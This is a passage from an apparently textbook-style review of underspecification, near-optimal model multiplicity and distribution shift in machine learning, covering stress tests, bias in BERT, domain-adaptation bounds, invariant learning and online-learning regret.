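Two of the tests concerned medical images. Ten networks for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. They performed alike on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on a fifth, unseen type. Two of the networks also gave well-matched probabilities for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. The evidence from ten networks for skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain this for all but one type, and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

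Fifteen networks for predicting kidney injury in hospital patients also had nearly equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times of day recorded in the test set and removed some laboratory tests from it, because the timing and choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine. The networks' performance fell by different amounts. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, these changes to the records altered the decisions for mostly different patients.

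The same team worked out the effect mathematically for a simple network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Two very large networks of this kind with independent random weights have almost the same risk on the training distribution. But someone who knows one network's weights can shift every input slightly in a direction that triples that network's risk and hardly affects the other's. The shift is a deliberate attack, so the result does not show how often ordinary changes to the inputs would have this effect.

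### Gender shortcuts in language models

BERT is a language model with up to 340 million parameters. It learns from general text and is then trained further, or fine-tuned, on a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues trained its largest version from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave 100 predictors per task.

One task was to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. To test for stereotypes, the team compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. A predictor that ignores gender scores both pairs about equally. The team then calculated the correlation between the difference in the two scores and the actual percentage of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among the 100 predictors, although their agreement with human judgements on the ordinary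 test was always between 0.87 and 0.90.

Another task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 predictors were right on 96.0% to 96.5% of ordinary examples, but the same kind of correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work that compared entirely different types of model found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing only the seed produced about as wide a range. The more accurate predictors did not clearly depend more on gender in either task, which suggests that a developer could reduce the dependence without losing accuracy.

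The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the five copies of BERT differed by 3.35 points before any fine-tuning. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data. A ranking based on one training run of each model may therefore reflect the seeds as much as the designs.

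### Why so many predictors tie

Parikh divides the causes of large sets of near-optimal predictors into statistical, structural and procedural ones. The division matters because more data affects each kind differently.

Statistical causes are noise and limited data. Suppose a label equals one measurement plus noise, and a second measurement is nearly a copy of the first. Both measurements and the noise have a variance of 1, and the correlation between the measurements is $\rho$. Predictor A returns the first measurement and predictor B the second. With squared error, A has a risk of 1 and B a risk of $1 + 2(1-\rho)$. For the expected difference between their scores to reach two standard errors, the number of test examples has to be about

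$$\frac{8}{1-\rho}$$

Distinguishing A from B takes 800 examples if the correlation is 0.99 and 80,000 if it is 0.9999. Doubling the variance of the noise doubles both numbers. In another population, where the two measurements are unrelated, B's risk is 3, three times A's. Any developer who had enough data from the first population would have avoided B.

If the two measurements always coincide in the first population, their correlation is 1 and no amount of data from that population will separate A from B. Parikh calls a cause structural if it persists with unlimited data of the same kind. Unrecorded variables are another structural cause. If doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients and nobody records how ill each patient was, the same records may fit both a helpful drug and a harmful one. Determining whether the drug helps or harms requires a different kind of data, such as an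 experiment, or an added assumption.

Parikh also counts the many equally low points in a neural network's loss as structural. Some of these points correspond to the same predictor with different weights, as when two units in a layer are swapped along with their connections. Others correspond to predictors that behave differently, and which of them training reaches depends on procedural causes such as the optimiser, the seed and when training stops.

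Restricting the class of predictors can also produce ties, because if the class leaves out the best predictor, several others may approximate it about equally well. Parikh describes an indirect effect of noise that Lesia Semenova and colleagues reported in 2023. Noisy labels widen the generalisation gap, so practitioners turn to simpler classes, where a larger share of the predictors tends to be near-optimal.

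*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts developers' choices by the reasons behind them. A developer may add a penalty for unfair errors on purpose, adopt a popular architecture by convention, and use whatever random seed the software supplies. Most choices mix these reasons. When developers on different projects follow the same convention, their models may fail on the same people.

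### Seeds and optimisers in newer experiments

The size of a near-optimal set is a poor guide to how much its members disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the examples, or only dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally gave the smallest near-optimal sets, because the accuracies were more spread out. Yet the members of those sets often disagreed more than the members of the larger sets that came from varying the example order or dropout. Their smaller size cannot explain this, because adding a member to a set never lowers its ambiguity.

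The choice of optimiser can matter more than the random seed. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with three optimisers, trained each combination 13 times and tested on 564,795 held-out observations. For 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, they found no statistically significant difference in error. Because this doesn't prove the errors were equal, they also tested whether the errors matched to within stated margins. Most networks had an error of about 0.58, and 31 pairs matched to within 0.005.

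To isolate the optimiser, Cortesi and colleagues then gave each architecture the same initial weights and the same order of examples under every optimiser. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from two different optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as predictions from repeated runs with either one. The differences between optimisers' predictions were 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while their errors differed in size by less than 0.7%. When the team used the forecasts to choose shares, some portfolios needed far more trading than others for a similar return relative to risk before trading costs. The team had tuned the step size and one other setting separately for each optimiser, so the experiment compares optimisers with their usual tuning, not the optimisation rules alone.

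In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. From the records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups of inmates. Two rules drawn at random made the same prediction for 91% of the people in the test set.

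Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest average agreement that is possible for $K$ yes-or-no predictors with a given average error. Agreement is lowest when the errors fall as evenly as possible across the people, and for large $K$ the limit is close to

$$1 - 2r(1-r)$$

where $r$ is the average error rate. With 78 rules and an error of 35%, roughly that of their basic model, the exact limit is 54%. The observed 91% is far higher because the rules mostly misjudged the same people, although they gave very different weights to the same facts. The rules disagreed mainly on people whose scores were close to the threshold.

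Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements may have helped narrow the set. For instance, they allowed only rules in which a more adverse fact never lowers a person's estimated risk. Many earlier studies that reported strong disagreement had required only accuracy. But even with 91% agreement between pairs, at least one of the 78 rules disagreed with the others on about 30% of people. The test used inmates from the same prison system, so it doesn't show how far the rules would agree elsewhere.

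### Whether scale reduces the effect

BiT's results are mixed evidence on whether larger models and more data solve the problem. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, and its runs disagreed on fewer images (6% of ImageNet and 25% of ObjectNet). But the spread in accuracy between its runs was several times larger on most stress tests than on ordinary images. On images with altered contrast, the spread was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50, though ResNet-50 was right on so few of these images that its runs had less room to differ.

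The BiT runs also shared their first and longest stage of training. The BERT experiment showed that this stage can itself produce differences, so varying only the final stage probably understates the effect. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that, as models grow, underspecification may account for a larger share of the improvement still possible on unfamiliar inputs.

BERT and BiT are small by current standards. To repeat the full experiment on one of today's leading language models, a developer would have to pay for its entire training several times.

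### Testing for the required behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues recommend turning each requirement into a stress test. Their experiments used three kinds:

- **Stratified tests** score groups of inputs separately, such as patients with different skin types.
- **Shifted tests** use a changed distribution, such as photographs from a new camera.
- **Contrastive tests** change one detail of an input and check whether the output responds as it should, as in the comparison of doctors with men and women.

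A stress test can rule out a predictor that passes an ordinary test, but only if someone has thought of the requirement it checks. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a predictor will pass another. In another experiment with BERT, the 100 predictors had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their ordinary accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. For nine of twelve stress tests, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and the stress-test score was below 0.2, and scores on most of the stress tests were only weakly related to each other.

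A stress-test result applies only to the trained predictor that was tested, not to the pipeline that produced it. If a hospital retrains its network with the same code and data, it has to test the new network too. If a developer trains 50 networks and keeps the one with the best stress-test score, that score will be too high, for the same reason that a validation score is too high when it is used to pick the best model. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), D'Amour and Heller add that testing is never finished, because the requirements and the world keep changing.

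### Combining predictors and using their disagreement

Instead of choosing one predictor, a developer can train several and average their outputs, which is called an ensemble. This often improves the iid score, because errors that the members do not share partly cancel. Frequent disagreement between the members can also be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The ResNet-50 runs disagreed about three times as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet.

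Neither use is dependable if the members share a defect. Ten predictors that all judge papayas by colour will make the same confident prediction about a soft green one, and they will all be wrong if softness decides the taste. D'Amour and colleagues point out that averaging over all the near-optimal predictors may also be worse than using one carefully chosen predictor if some of them are known to do badly in a new setting.

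To resolve disagreements between predictors, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 rules assigns, by analogy with the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in favour of the accused. Compared with their basic model, this lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. The average of the accuracies on the two groups hardly changed, at about 70%, so the method mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. The outcome also depends on the number of rules, since adding a rule can only lower a person's score or leave it unchanged.

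### Training predictors to differ

Different seeds may all lead to the same shortcut, in which case the ensemble will not reveal it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore trained several networks together and penalised them for depending on the same features. The gradient of a network's output with respect to the input shows which small changes in the input would alter the output most. For each pair of networks $f_1$ and $f_2$, they added a penalty equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

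$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

The penalty is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. On its own, it tended to produce networks that depended on different isolated pixels, because a network can keep the penalty low without using any meaningful new feature. Teney and colleagues added a second penalty that pushes each network to respond only to the kinds of variation found in natural images. They learned these kinds of variation from unlabelled images, including some from the test sets.

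They tested the method on collages made of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four determined the label. In each of four tests, only one picture still predicted the label, and the other three were random. An ordinary network was right 99.8% of the time when the handwritten digit was the reliable picture and about half the time, no better than guessing, in the other three tests. They also trained eight networks to differ from one another and then fine-tuned them. The best of these networks for each test was right on 99.7%, 91%, 81% and 67% of collages. Networks trained directly for each test did about as well. Averaging the predictions of several networks failed completely.

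A more realistic trial tested tumour recognition in tissue images from hospitals outside the training set. The best of 12 diverse predictors, after fine-tuning and combination, reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Achieving that result depends on identifying the best predictor, and accuracy at the original hospitals did not help with this. Teney and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals would be enough to choose well. Diverse training therefore produces better candidates, but the developer still needs information from the new setting, or knowledge of the task, to choose between them.

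### Building in what people already know

Developers can also rule out some near-optimal predictors before training. Singh and Castillo did this by requiring that adverse facts never lower a person's estimated risk. D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney predictor's inputs, and a network trained without it had the same iid score. They expect this to be common. If many predictors tie and some have the desired property, requiring it shouldn't reduce accuracy on the training distribution.

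However, the constraint has to be correct. Kidney function varies somewhat over the day, so the time of a measurement reflects more than hospital routine. As Parikh notes, a restriction that keeps the true predictor and excludes bad ones shrinks the near-optimal set, but one that excludes the true predictor can leave many equally poor approximations. Developers usually choose a restriction without knowing whether it excludes the true predictor. A constraint also affects only the behaviour it covers, so the network without the time of day could still depend on which laboratory tests the doctors had ordered.

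### Many good models as an opportunity

Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argued in 2024 that having a large set of near-optimal predictors is often an advantage. If thousands of predictors are about equally accurate, some are probably simple enough for a person to read, or fairer than the rest, and a developer can choose one of those with almost no loss of accuracy. Parikh cites their results on a set of credit records. They measured the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen bad borrower than to a randomly chosen good one. This chance was 80.1% for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs, 79.2% for a neural network, and 75.7% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

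The argument for simple models depends on how much of the class is near-optimal. Parikh reports that Semenova and colleagues found more than 10% of the class to be near-optimal on some benchmark datasets. If one predictor in ten is good enough, a collection of simple predictors spread throughout the class is likely to include a good one. The evidence comes mainly from noisy tables, such as credit or court records. When labels contain no noise and follow a complicated rule, simple predictors may do clearly worse, and the near-optimal set tends to be smaller.

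The credit models also depended on different information. Scrambling one summary measure of credit risk raised the loss of a boosted-tree model by 18%, while the logistic regression depended most on the share of available credit that people were using. A single accurate model is therefore not enough to establish which facts matter for repaying a loan. Comparing many near-optimal models gives a range for each fact's importance, and it is safer to draw conclusions from facts that matter in all of them.

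A developer can check whether a rule is readable, or whether it treats the groups in the existing data alike, without collecting new data. But having many candidate rules helps with inputs outside the existing data only if the developer has some way to tell which rules will do well on them.

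## When future inputs come from a different distribution

Choosing a rule for unfamiliar inputs requires some knowledge of how they differ from familiar ones. A developer who uses a predictor in another hospital, country or year has to assume that part of the old distribution still holds, and the guarantees available depend on that assumption.

### What can change

The probability of an input $x$ together with a label $y$ factors in two ways:

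$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Researchers name a distribution shift after the factor that changes.

| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | The market sells more soft papayas, but those of a given colour and softness taste good as often as before |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A disease becomes rarer, but its symptoms are the same |
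| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | possibly $p(x)$ | A new user wants the newsletters that earlier users marked as spam |

Covariate shift can raise a predictor's risk even though the correct answer for each input stays the same. If a predictor errs on 2% of ordinary papayas and 40% of an unusual variety, its risk is 2.4% when that variety makes up 1% of the market and 21% when it makes up half.

Under label shift, the best answer for the same input can change. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. If half of all patients have the disease, 90% of those who test positive are ill. If 1% have it, only 8% are. Diagnosing patients by their test result is wrong for 10% of them in both populations, but in the second, always answering "healthy" is wrong for only 1%.

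Real changes often mix these types. A new scanner may also make the same tumours look different. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this change in $p(x \mid y)$ mechanism shift. Unlabelled inputs can reveal a change in $p(x)$, but if $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same, detecting the change requires new labels.

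### Reweighting the old examples

Under covariate shift, old labelled examples can still measure the risk on new inputs if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. With $p$ as the old distribution of inputs and $q$ as the new one,

$$R_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

The ratio is the importance weight. Importance sampling for rare failures uses the same weight, but here the developer cannot choose which distribution the examples come from. Suppose 10% of papayas were soft in the old market and 50% are soft in the new one. Each soft papaya in the old sample then counts 5 times, and each hard one counts 5/9 times. A predictor that is wrong on 2% of hard papayas and 20% of soft ones has a risk of 3.8% in the old market. Averaging its errors with these weights gives 11%, which is its risk in the new market.

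Large weights make the estimate noisy, because a few examples dominate it. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the actual size by the average squared weight. The 10,000 old papayas count as about 3,600 here, and would count as about 400 if only 1% of them had been soft. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, prove a guarantee for weighted training that gets looser as the largest weight grows. They suggest capping the weights, which makes the estimate less noisy but somewhat biased.

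Weighting fails for inputs that the old distribution could not produce, because there are no examples of them to weight. If such inputs make up 10% of the new distribution, the predictor may get all, some or none of them right, so its risk can lie anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide.

### A bound on the new risk

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that doesn't assume covariate shift. Call the old distribution the source $S$ and the new one the target $T$. For yes-or-no labels and the 0-1 loss, every predictor $f$ in a class $H$ satisfies

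$$R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The first term is the ordinary risk on the source. The second is half the divergence between the two distributions of inputs, and equals the largest change in how often any two predictors in the class disagree:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) = \max_{f, f' \in H} \big|P_S(f \ne f') - P_T(f \ne f')\big|$$

The third term is the combined risk of the best single predictor for both distributions:

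$$\lambda = \min_{g \in H} \big(R_S(g) + R_T(g)\big)$$

For the proof, let $g$ be the predictor that attains this minimum.

1. On a target input, $f$ can be wrong only if $g$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $R_T(f) \le R_T(g) + P_T(f \ne g)$.
2. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most $\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)$.
3. On a source input they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so $P_S(f \ne g) \le R_S(f) + R_S(g)$.

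With a source risk of 5%, a half-divergence of 8 points and a $\lambda$ of 3 points, the target risk is at most 16%.

The divergence can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The classifier must output "target" wherever a chosen pair of predictors in $H$ disagrees. If the best such classifier has error rate $e$ on an equal mixture of source and target inputs, half the divergence is $1 - 2e$. Finding the best one is usually infeasible, and a worse one gives an estimate that is too low. The estimate also needs a lot of data. For half-planes, the correction for finite samples adds 32 points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and about 4 with a million. If the classifier can separate source and target inputs perfectly, as large networks often can with photographs from different cameras, half the divergence is 1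 and the bound is vacuous.

Nobody can compute $\lambda$ without target labels, because it includes $R_T(g)$. The developer has to assume that some predictor in the class does well on both distributions. For spam this may be reasonable, since users mostly agree on what spam is.

### When no learner can succeed

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a better learning algorithm could do without one of these assumptions. In a version of the paper's example, the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The source inputs are the odd numbers, all labelled "no", and the target inputs are the even numbers, all labelled "yes". Each predictor outputs "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it.

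This is covariate shift, because each number always has the same label. The divergence is tiny, because every interval contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even numbers. One threshold classifies the source perfectly, and a different one classifies the target perfectly. But any single threshold's error rates on the source and the target add up to at least 100%, so $\lambda$ is as large as it could be, and a threshold that fits the source perfectly gets every target label wrong.

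No other learner can reliably do better. Suppose the even numbers are either all "yes" or all "no". The learner receives the same labelled odd numbers and unlabelled even numbers in both cases, so it returns the same predictor. That predictor's target risks in the two cases sum to 1. For every learner, one of the cases therefore gives a risk of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, however large the samples. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove the same result when $\lambda$ is small but the divergence is large. Assuming covariate shift therefore doesn't remove the need for either of the other two assumptions.

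Reweighting can also backfire. Suppose softness runs from 0 to 100, source papayas are spread evenly over that range, and all are tasty except those between 85 and 95. Target papayas all lie between 95 and 100. The best threshold for the source classifies everything above 85 as bad, which is wrong only for the softest 5%. Reweighting gives no weight to papayas below 95, so the learner predicts that all target papayas are tasty. This is correct if the old rule still holds, but wrong for every target papaya if very soft papayas on the new island taste bad. The learner's data are identical in both cases.

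Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect.

Labelled examples from the target distribution avoid much of this difficulty. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 of them are enough to estimate a fixed predictor's target risk to within 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the divergence and $\lambda$.

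### A shortcut that beats a sound feature

Suppose a predictor can use either of two yes-or-no features. The first, a shortcut, matches the label 95% of the time in training but 10% of the time after the distribution changes. The second, a sound feature, matches it 90% of the time throughout. The shortcut will score higher on a validation set drawn from the training distribution, and more data from that distribution will make the choice of the shortcut more certain. After the change, the shortcut will be wrong on 90% of inputs, while the sound feature will be wrong on 10%.

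The shortcut is better on the training distribution, so the random seed isn't just breaking a tie between near-optimal predictors. Using both features doesn't help. Suppose yes and no are equally common and the two features err independently. When they disagree in training, the shortcut is right about twice as often as the sound feature, so the best possible predictor always follows the shortcut.

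The bound is high enough to cover this failure. The features disagree on 14% of inputs in training and 82% later. If they are the only two predictors in the class, half the divergence is the difference, 68 points. The sound feature gives a $\lambda$ of 20 points. The bound on the shortcut's later risk is therefore 5 + 68 + 20 = 93%, close to the true 90%. The bound for the sound feature is 98%, although its true risk is still 10%.

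A developer with only unlabelled inputs would see the disagreement rise from 14% to 82% but couldn't tell which feature had failed. A few labels from the new distribution would show which one. If just over 6% of the validation examples came from the new distribution, the reliable feature would score higher.

A standard test of this kind uses coloured images of handwritten digits. Colour is correlated with the label in some sets of images, and the correlation is reversed in another. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the usual methods did well on the sets where colour helped and badly on the reversed one. Adding another training set with the original correlation left a large gap between these results, while adding one with the reversed correlation narrowed the gap considerably.

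Learners may use a shortcut even when a sound feature alone would be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this in linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on easy tasks. They traced the problem to two effects of the shortcut on the training data, one geometric and one statistical.

### How accuracy on old and new inputs compares

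Models that are better on the old distribution are often better on the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the new distribution against its accuracy on the old one. They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The points then often lay close to a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation the line accounts for.

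| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a re-created test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | other cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | images with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

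The line was usually well below the one where new and old accuracy are equal, as with the re-created ImageNet test set. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data mostly moved it along the line. The divergence bound can't explain this pattern, because it makes the new accuracy predictable only when the new and old accuracies are almost the same.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does produce a line. Each class is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$. The accuracy of a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is then

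$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so moving the centres has little effect on accuracy. The probit of the new accuracy is therefore about $\alpha/\gamma$ times the probit of the old accuracy. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to about 92%, and an accuracy of 84% falls to about 76%.

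The argument requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier and the clouds to keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise varied in the same way as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

They also found a clear exception in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from another hospital.

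### When better scores go with worse results

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that differed only in random seed and retrained the last layer of each on Camelyon17 for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the old hospitals and lowered it at the new one. Classifiers trained to differ from each other covered a wider range and made the pattern clearer. The two accuracies rose together up to a point, beyond which one rose while the other fell.

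An earlier large study had found no such trade-off. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only those retrained for ten passes, the downward trend disappeared from their data as well. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets. In these cases, a developer who selects models by accuracy on the old distribution will discard the ones that perform best on the new one.

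The evidence suggests that under many mild shifts, models with higher accuracy on the original test set also have higher accuracy on the shifted one, but a developer can't tell in advance whether a particular shift is one of them. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines how noisy training data can also break this relation. Results on one shifted test set don't reliably predict results on another, either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tracked language models' scores on several such sets during fine-tuning. After adjusting for accuracy on the original task, it found that scores on some pairs of sets rose together, while on other pairs one rose as the other fell.

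Randomly splitting a mixed collection into training and test sets can hide how much worse a model does on a new source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluated classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. One of them ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time on held-out examples from the training sources. This fell to 91.2% when the test examples came from a source left out of training, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs was about thirty times as high.

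With language models, the result can also depend on when during training the developer tests. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had improved little or got worse on several other tests. After eight passes, its accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% in science. Training on another mathematics collection, with lower-quality solutions, lowered its programming score to 20.4%. The long solutions also weakened the models' resistance to harmful requests, which a test of reasoning alone would not have shown.

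In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models on abstract puzzles and found gains of up to 14.6 points on realistic tasks. Transfer between puzzle types was uneven. Training on deduction improved results on induction puzzles in nine of 16 comparisons, while training on abduction (inferring the most likely explanation) improved them in five.

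### Training for distributions not yet seen

Extra information can help a learner reject a shortcut. Teney and colleagues, in their work on underspecification, mention data from several environments as one source of such information. Suppose the training data in the shortcut example came equally from two hospitals. The shortcut agrees with the label 97% of the time at one hospital and 93% at the other, while the sound feature agrees 90% of the time at both. The pooled data still favour the shortcut, but only the shortcut's reliability varies between hospitals.

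Invariant learning looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The best-known version is invariant risk minimisation, which, as *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes it, learns features that support the same optimal predictor in every environment. If $\phi$ turns an input into features and $w$ turns features into a prediction, the method minimises the total risk over the environments, subject to

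$$w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

The shortcut fails this condition because the probability of the label given the shortcut differs between the hospitals. If the shortcut had agreed with the label 95% of the time at both hospitals, the method would not have rejected it.

Worst-case training instead minimises the highest risk in any group of training examples. The risk on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The method therefore protects against any change in the groups' proportions, but whether it avoids the shortcut depends on how the examples are grouped. With the two hospitals as groups, the shortcut's highest risk is 7% and the sound feature's is 10%, so worst-case training still picks the shortcut. If one group contains the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label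 and the other contains the exceptions, the shortcut is wrong on every example in the second group, and the method picks the sound feature. Somebody has to know about the shortcut to form those groups.

Loukas and colleagues drop the groups and consider every distribution that is sufficiently spread out over the possible inputs. They measure spread by entropy and let $\gamma$ be the shortfall from the entropy of the uniform distribution. If a predictor has a risk of $r$ under the uniform distribution, its risk under any distribution with a shortfall of at most $\gamma$ is no more than

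$$\min\left\{\frac{\gamma + \ln 2}{\ln(1/r)},\; r + \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2}}\right\}$$

A distribution spread evenly over half the possible inputs has a shortfall of $\ln 2$. If a predictor has a risk of 1% on the uniform distribution, the bound on its risk at that shortfall is 30%, because another distribution with the same shortfall may concentrate on the predictor's mistakes. Loukas and colleagues prove that if training can reach the same risk on any distribution, training on the uniform one gives the lowest worst-case risk. This result ignores inductive bias, and uniform samples of something like all natural images are not available.

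Methods designed for this problem have a poor record on benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven datasets, using three ways to choose their settings. Careful ordinary training on the pooled data matched the best results on all the datasets. Choosing settings is especially hard here because labels from the new distribution would not be available in practice, and choosing by score on the old one may favour models that rely on shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

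Later work questioned the benchmarks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the protocol for allowing pretrained weights, which may bring in information about the test domain, and for using only one test domain at a time. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, did well on them without further training, possibly because it had seen similar images. The tie between special methods and ordinary training is good evidence against claims that the special methods were clearly better, but benchmarks with mild shifts can't settle whether they help when a shortcut reverses.

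Training a model not to rely on shortcuts can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, using growing proportions of examples in which a shortcut misleads. Their accuracy rose on examples with kinds of shortcut left out of the fine-tuning but fell on ordinary images.

### Learning without a distribution

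Online learning makes no assumption about where inputs come from. In the basic version, an adversary may choose every input and label. The learner has $N$ predictors, follows one of them on each input and then finds out the right answer. Its regret after $T$ inputs is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single predictor. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes a restricted version in which the adversary picks each new domain from mixtures of a fixed set.

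One method, exponential weights, gives every predictor a starting weight of 1. After each input, it multiplies each predictor's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the predictor's loss on that input, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a step size. The learner picks a predictor to follow at random, with probability proportional to its weight. $L$ is the learner's expected total loss, and $L^*$ is the best predictor's total loss.

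1. The weights add up to $N$ at the start. At the end, their sum is at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, the best predictor's weight alone.
2. If the learner's expected loss on an input is $m$, the sum shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta m + \eta^2/8}$, by the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality. After $T$ inputs it is therefore at most $N e^{-\eta L + T\eta^2/8}$.
3. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives $L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$.
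4. The right-hand side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and then

$$L - L^* \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

| Predictors | Inputs | Extra mistakes at most | Per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 59 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 263 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,858 | 0.19% |

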